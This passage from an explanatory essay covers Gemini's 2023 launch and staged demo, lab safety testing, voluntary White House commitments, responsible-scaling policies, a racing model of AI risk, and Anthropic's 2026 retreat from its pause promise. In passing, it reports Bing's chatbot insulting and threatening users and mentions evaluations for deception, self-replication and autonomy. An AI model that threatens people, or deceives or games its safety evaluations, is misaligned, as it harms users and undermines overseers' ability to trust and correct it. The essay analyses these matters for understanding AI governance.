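| Gemini Ultra | Google | 83.7% | 90.04% (32 attempts) |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection | 79.6% | – |
| PaLM 2-L | Google | 78.4% | – |
| Grok-1 | xAI | 73.0% | – |
| Gemini Pro | Google | 71.8% | 79.13% (8 attempts) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 70% | – |
| Llama 2 | Meta | 68.0% | – |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | – | 78.5% (1 attempt) |

The scores in one column aren't comparable with those in the other. Claude 2 scored 78.5% with a single reasoned answer after five examples, while Inflection-2 answered directly, so the scores don't show that Claude 2 was weaker. Meta had also adjusted Llama 2's score to allow for exam questions in its training data, which the other companies may not have done. The table does support a rough grouping, with GPT-4 and Ultra well ahead of the other models. The start-ups had matched or passed GPT-3.5 within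 a year or two of being founded.

Gemini Pro's place in the table matters most for what people could use in December. When it answered directly, it scored below Grok-1 and well below the largest version of PaLM 2, Google's previous model. With eight reasoned attempts, it scored just above PaLM 2, which didn't have the same help. Pro did much better at programming, where its 67.7% on HumanEval was about equal to GPT-4's published score. Casey Newton, who interviewed Pichai and Hassabis for Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini*, thought Pro was best seen as an answer to GPT-3.5, and most coverage agreed.

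So Google had roughly caught up with GPT-4 in the laboratory by the end of 2023, and in its products a couple of months later. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, and Sam Altman had already told the *Financial Times* that the company was working on its next model.

### The demonstration video

Most people first encountered Gemini through a video, *Hands on with Gemini*, rather than a table of scores. In it, someone draws, shows objects and does tricks at a desk while talking to Gemini, which seems to watch and reply aloud immediately. The video had 1.6 million YouTube views when the BBC published *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*.

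Google's staff had given Gemini still frames from the footage and typed prompts, rather than live video and sound, and the voice in the video was reading those prompts out. The video also left out much of the help they gave it. When the presenter squeezes a rubber duck, Gemini appears to work out from the squeak what the duck is made of, but someone had typed that it squeaked. Gemini also seems to invent a game of guessing countries on a map, but the staff had written the rules and shown it examples of a right and a wrong guess.

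Google had published much of this itself on launch day in a blog post for developers, *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), which sets out the prompts one by one. For a trick with a ball under three cups, staff told Gemini where the ball started and took it through two swaps before asking about a third. Chen admits that Gemini sometimes got the answer wrong. When shown a picture of a fist, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors once it was shown all three hand shapes together and given a hint that this was a game.

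The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote that the video implied a smooth spoken conversation with a model that could see, but that the reality was "quite different from what Google seemed to be suggesting". HotHardware's *Google Confirms Its Awesome Gemini AI Demo Was Staged And Explains Why* quotes the passage. The video carried a notice that Google had cut the delays and shortened the replies, but it didn't mention typed prompts or still pictures.

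Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's technical leaders, defended the video, saying that the prompts and outputs were real but shortened for brevity, and that the aim was to inspire developers (The Decoder, *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo*, 2023). Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president in charge of Bard, went further and called the video "completely real" at a conference (Robison, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, 2023).

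This defence doesn't address the critics' complaint, which was that the video showed a product that didn't exist, one that could follow live speech and video without prompting. Few of them disputed that Gemini had produced the answers. Chen's post is good evidence that Google wasn't trying to keep the method secret, but viewers had to find the post themselves. Google also didn't need to present Gemini this way, because a model that could follow a cup game from a few photographs was impressive enough in 2023.

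### Safety checks before and after release

Google gave safety testing as the reason for holding Ultra back. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that outside experts were still red-teaming it (deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully) and that Google was refining it further with human feedback. Hassabis told Newton that the testing period was partly for safety and partly to see how else Google could improve the model, so we can't tell how much of the delay was for safety alone. During the two-month delay, Google could advertise Ultra's scores while hardly anyone outside the company could check them.

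In the launch post, Pichai and Hassabis said Gemini had been through the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google model. Google had tested it with Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of 100,000 pieces of web text that researchers use to see whether a model responds with abuse, and had built classifiers, separate programs that pick out violent or stereotyped material. Outside groups were testing the models for weaknesses that Google's staff might miss. Google had also researched more serious dangers, including cyber-offence (helping people attack computer systems), persuasion and autonomy.

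The December technical report describes this process in detail but gives few results. Some of the process was well designed. A group separate from the developers ran the tests for Google's internal reviews, using material the developers had not trained on, and gave the developers only general findings. This makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests. The listed tests covered biological hazards, persuasion and cybersecurity, but not autonomy. Google published neither the scores from these tests nor the outside testers' findings.

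The safety chapter's only table of results is about accuracy. Further training cut Pro's rate of factual errors on a set of test questions from 7.9% to 3.4%. Before that training, Pro never flagged unanswerable questions, and afterwards it flagged about 69% of them. To reduce harmful answers, Google used a method loosely based on Anthropic's Constitutional AI, with its own content policies as the written principles. Google reported that the method dealt with most of the harmful replies it had identified in Pro, but didn't give a number. Andy Matuschak had asked why other labs would take up Anthropic's safety work, and Google had now taken up some of it.

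Google promised to add more detail before releasing Ultra widely. Ultra came out on 8 February 2024 in a paid service called Gemini Advanced, and Google renamed Bard to Gemini at the same time. The later revision of *Gemini* uses those names and keeps the same MMLU scores. It separates the versions for Google's chatbot from those for developers, and repeats the accuracy test on the developers' version of Pro. The error rate falls by less there, from 6.7% to 3.8%, though the paper still describes it as halved.

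Google DeepMind researchers published fuller results in March 2024, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They tested Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, the ability to spread and sustain themselves, and the ability to reason about themselves. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but did report early warning signs. By then Pro had been public for more than three months and Ultra for about six weeks. The delay probably did little harm, since models of similar strength were already on the market. But outsiders had to rely on Google's own account of the results when they might have wanted to object to a release.

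Governments were supposed to provide another check. Google confirmed at the launch that it was "in the process" of giving Britain's new AI Safety Institute access to its most capable models (Williams, 2023, *Google upgrades Bard with 'most capable' AI model to date*). Hassabis promised in the launch post that Google would keep working with governments as it developed Gemini, but he didn't say which results it would share or when. The British arrangement lasted, and in December 2025 Google DeepMind and the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, signed an agreement on joint safety research. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) presented the agreement as an expansion of the two organisations' earlier work.

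### Google's recovery since

Gemini's first months were rough. In February 2024, Google stopped it from generating pictures of people after it produced historically absurd ones, such as Black soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms. Later versions did much better. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Fortune (2025) judged that the company was far ahead of where it had been when ChatGPT set off a "code red" inside Google. Within weeks, OpenAI declared its own code red in response to Gemini.

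By 2026, Google's money had become one of DeepMind's main advantages, although Hassabis had spent years trying to get the lab out of Google. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* reported in March 2026 that Google could pay for much of its AI construction out of its ordinary profits, while OpenAI was projecting losses of $14 billion for the year and testing advertisements. Hassabis said his lab felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions". By late 2026, Google's current models, the Gemini 4 family, were among the strongest available to the public, alongside those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

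## What did the companies promise on safety, and did competition weaken it?

On 21 July 2023, ten days after Anthropic released Claude 2, seven companies made safety promises to President Biden's White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These were the AI industry's first major safety promises to a government. By the end of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI had also written stricter rules for themselves.

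### The White House commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to:

1. red-team their models, using outside experts as well as staff, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and the ability to copy themselves;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
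3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal insiders;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and pictures, for example with watermarks;
6. publish reports on significant new models, covering their abilities, limits and safety tests;
7. do research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

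The companies had their own reasons to keep some of these commitments. No lab wants its weights stolen, and the eighth commitment is close to marketing. Outside testing and publishing results were more demanding, since either can delay a launch or embarrass the company. But the White House set no deadlines or penalties and appointed nobody to check compliance. The companies intended the commitments to last until laws covered much the same issues.

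The commitments that concerned particular models also covered very few of them, only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House named GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 among the models a new one had to surpass. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought this focus on frontier models notable. It makes some sense, because a model no stronger than those already on sale probably adds little danger. But as CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out, even a model as capable as GPT-4 was exempt. Companies that were still catching up therefore had the fewest obligations, and in late 2023 that included nearly all of them.

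Gemini Pro was clearly exempt, although Google tested it anyway. Inflection-2 was too, since Inflection itself ranked it below GPT-4. Gemini Ultra's status is less clear. It was about level with GPT-4 on text when Google tested both the same way, which would leave it outside the scope. But Google advertised it as the best model on 30 of 32 benchmarks, which made an exemption hard to claim. If Ultra was covered, Google had committed to publishing a report on its safety tests. The fullest results came out about six weeks after the release, and the commitment set no deadline.

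Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House changed the scope for this round to models stronger than the signing company's previous best. That wording would clearly have covered Ultra and Inflection-2.

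Neither xAI nor Mistral signed in either round. At the time of the July round, xAI had been announced only nine days earlier, and Mistral had not yet released a model. Both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories agreed to publish a plan for managing severe risks and to hold back a model if they could not keep those risks acceptable. xAI published a draft plan in February 2025 and a full version that August. Mistral signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

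### The companies' own rules

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after the White House announcement. In their joint statement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), they promised to support safety research, agree on good practice and share what they learned with governments. Founding the Forum helped them meet the second White House commitment, which was to set up or join such a body. They gave it no power to discipline members. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, suggested that it might be the first true AI lobby. The Forum could both lobby and support safety work. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

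On 19 September Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first document of its kind. Anthropic (2023) adapted the policy's safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs, where the precautions get stricter as the germs get deadlier. It placed Claude 2 at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous ability but are too unreliable to add much to what a search engine offers. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or would succeed at half of a set of tasks needed to survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

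Each level came with required safeguards. Before releasing a level 3 model, Anthropic would have experts try to get seriously dangerous help from it, and would release it only if they failed. Anthropic would also need security strong enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the weights. If a model got close to level 3 before that security was ready, Anthropic would stop training it.

For this to work, Anthropic had to notice the danger in time. It planned to test a model each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power the model would have needed without improvements in training methods. Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the dangerous amount. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units, the tests should give a warning from 10 units onwards. A model that passed at 9 units would be tested again by 36, and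 should fail then, well short of 60. The plan's weakness is that it assumes someone can estimate in advance how much effective compute would make a model dangerous.

Anthropic also said in a footnote that it would not judge a model's danger relative to what other companies' language models could already do, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". It allowed for looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe.

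OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. OpenAI would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act on its own. For weapons, "medium" meant giving useful help to people who were already experts, and "high" could mean giving it to someone who had taken an introductory biology course. OpenAI would rate each model before and after adding safeguards. It could release only models rated medium or below on the second rating, and would stop developing any still rated critical.

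SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) reported that OpenAI's management would make these decisions, but its board could overrule Sam Altman. The board had dismissed Altman a month earlier, accusing him of not being "consistently candid" with it, but gave way after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board never tied the dismissal to a particular safety decision, so the crisis is poor evidence of corner-cutting, but it showed that a board may find such a power hard to use.

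### Did the companies keep their promises to the White House?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. The researchers looked for evidence in what the 16 signatories (Apple had joined in 2024) had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company, agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

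OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0% and Google at 76.7%. The average was 53%. Inflection scored 36.7%, by far the lowest of the original seven, but Microsoft had hired away most of its staff nine months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

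A count of public documents can't show how safe a company is. A company may protect its weights well without publishing how, and only the sixth commitment required anyone to publish anything. Companies could also get some points easily. Those that made no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking, and Meta got the point for protecting children although its encrypted messaging makes abuse harder to detect. A report on a week of hurried testing could score as high as one on six months of careful work. Wang and colleagues also had no scores from before July 2023, so their results can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, or whether competition later weakened them.

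### How a race could make AI more dangerous

In a racing dynamic, each lab takes less care because it fears that a rival will get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this. Each lab has a level of skill and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution slows a lab down, so its score is its skill minus its caution, and the lab with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance of disaster is one minus the winner's caution, so the other labs' caution doesn't affect it.

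A fully cautious lab with a skill of 0.6 scores 0.6 − 1, or −0.4. A lab with a skill of 0.4 beats it if its own caution is below 0.8, which puts the risk of disaster above 20%.

The better lab can respond by cutting its own caution, and the other can cut further, until neither gains by continuing. If each knows the other's skill and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, the better lab ends up with a caution of 0.2. To catch up, its rival would have to cut its caution to zero, which isn't worth doing because it guarantees a disaster. The better lab wins, as it would have if both had stayed fully cautious, but now with an 80% risk of disaster. If the labs mind losing only half as much, the risk is 60%.

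More competitors usually raise the risk. If skill ranges from 0 to 1, the labs are as hostile as in the first case, and nobody knows how skilled anyone is, the risk is 50% with two labs and 80% with five. If everyone knows everyone's skill, it rises to 67% and 83%, because a leader who can see a close rival takes more chances. By this reasoning, Google's merger made the race a little safer, while the arrival of xAI and Mistral made it more dangerous, as did benchmark tables that showed the labs how close they were.

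These percentages follow from the assumptions and aren't forecasts. In the model, one race has one winner, and caution only slows a lab down. In 2023 several companies could gain customers at once, and businesses had reason to prefer a chatbot that wouldn't embarrass them. But a lab that believes the first AGI will decide everything may behave as if the model were true.

### Did the labs cut corners in 2023?

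Some of the clearest evidence that competition weakened safety comes from inside Google. Alba and Love reported that employees said the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT. In another article, they wrote that a Google executive had overruled a staff review that found Bard unready for release. The executive said she had listed more risks in the review and sent it to senior leaders, who chose a limited launch. In February, Microsoft launched its new Bing, which ran on an early version of GPT-4. Ten days later it capped conversations at five exchanges, because in longer ones the chatbot had insulted and threatened people.

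Executives spoke openly about the pressure. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Sundar Pichai said that merging Google's labs would "significantly accelerate" its progress, and Demis Hassabis spoke of wartime. But a company can move faster by working harder or assigning more people to a project, so these remarks alone don't show that anyone skipped a safety check.

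There is also evidence of restraint. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it under its own name. Google held Ultra back for two months, at least partly for safety, although it was behind and had strong commercial reasons to hurry. Competition can also spread safety policies, if no lab wants to be the only one without them. Anthropic introduced its policy in September 2023, when no other lab had one like it. OpenAI had one by December and Google DeepMind by the following May. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks by early 2026.

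Competition seems to have weakened safety in 2023, even as the labs took on new safety work. They rushed out chatbots that were unreliable and sometimes nasty, and the harm was mostly limited because the models were weak. Over the same months they began to test for far worse dangers, which hardly anyone had done before. But the new policies demanded little of the labs at first, so they didn't show whether a lab would keep a promise to pause when pausing would be expensive. Anthropic noted that its own policy did not change how people could use Claude, and no lab announced in 2023 that such a policy had stopped it training a model.

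### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic loosened its policy in stages. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that in October 2024 it replaced fixed tests with a broader case that a model was safe enough, and allowed six months instead of three between some rounds of testing. Williams and Freund note that this version also widened the emergency exception, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* introduced a similar exception in April 2025.

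The policy did have practical effects. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its level 3 safeguards for the first time, including programs that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The same month, it narrowed the security standard so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. Anthropic argued that the change hardly affected the risk because so few employees could carry out such a theft. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change just before it had to meet the standard, which looks bad.

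On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done little, and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the next levels alone. Its main argument was that if one careful lab stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

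This is the reasoning of the racing model, and the clearest case of competition weakening a 2023 promise. Anthropic had expressly refused to use other companies' models as an excuse, but it now cited those companies' behaviour as a reason to promise less. It also acted early, since in its July 2026 revision Anthropic still described careful labs pausing and careless ones overtaking them as a situation that "has not yet arisen".

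Critics called this a broken promise. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely saw it that way. Williams and Freund were more forgiving. They had never thought a pause likely, noted that the exception already made the promise conditional, and preferred an honest policy to one Anthropic wouldn't follow. The critics are closer to right about the 2023 policy, because its exception covered only an extreme emergency. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, had also called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

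Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public reports, which it mostly writes itself, on the risks of its models. It still promises to delay a very capable model if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor close to building such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither condition covers a close race against careless rivals, which is the most dangerous situation in the racing model, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

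### Calls to slow down together

If no lab can slow down alone, the obvious alternative is for all of them to slow down at once. Armstrong and his colleagues made the same point in 2013, suggesting agreements that would let the teams stop undercutting one another on safety. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace across the industry, and Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

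Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) outlines its principles, which include compulsory risk assessments, outside audits, and evaluators who work inside the labs with access like an employee's. Amodei also wants a speed limit to keep AI systems from improving themselves in a runaway loop. Anthropic meanwhile delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to work on safeguards.

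Many people are suspicious when a leading company asks for rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower pace can preserve a leader's advantage, and a large company can pay for audits more easily than a start-up can. From the political right, The Patriot Post asked who would gain most from the rules in *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described an unfriendly reception to his appeal outside Anthropic. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model doesn't seem to have worried investors, since its shares jumped on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

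The suspicion is reasonable, but any pause helps somebody, so it can't settle whether slowing down is a good idea. The pause Musk signed up to in March 2023 would have helped a newcomer with no model, and this one would help the leader. The more important questions are who would enforce the limits and whether they would bind Anthropic when it wanted to go faster. Amodei's proposals would have the government do much of the enforcing, but for now Anthropic enforces its own delay. Amodei said he could extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).
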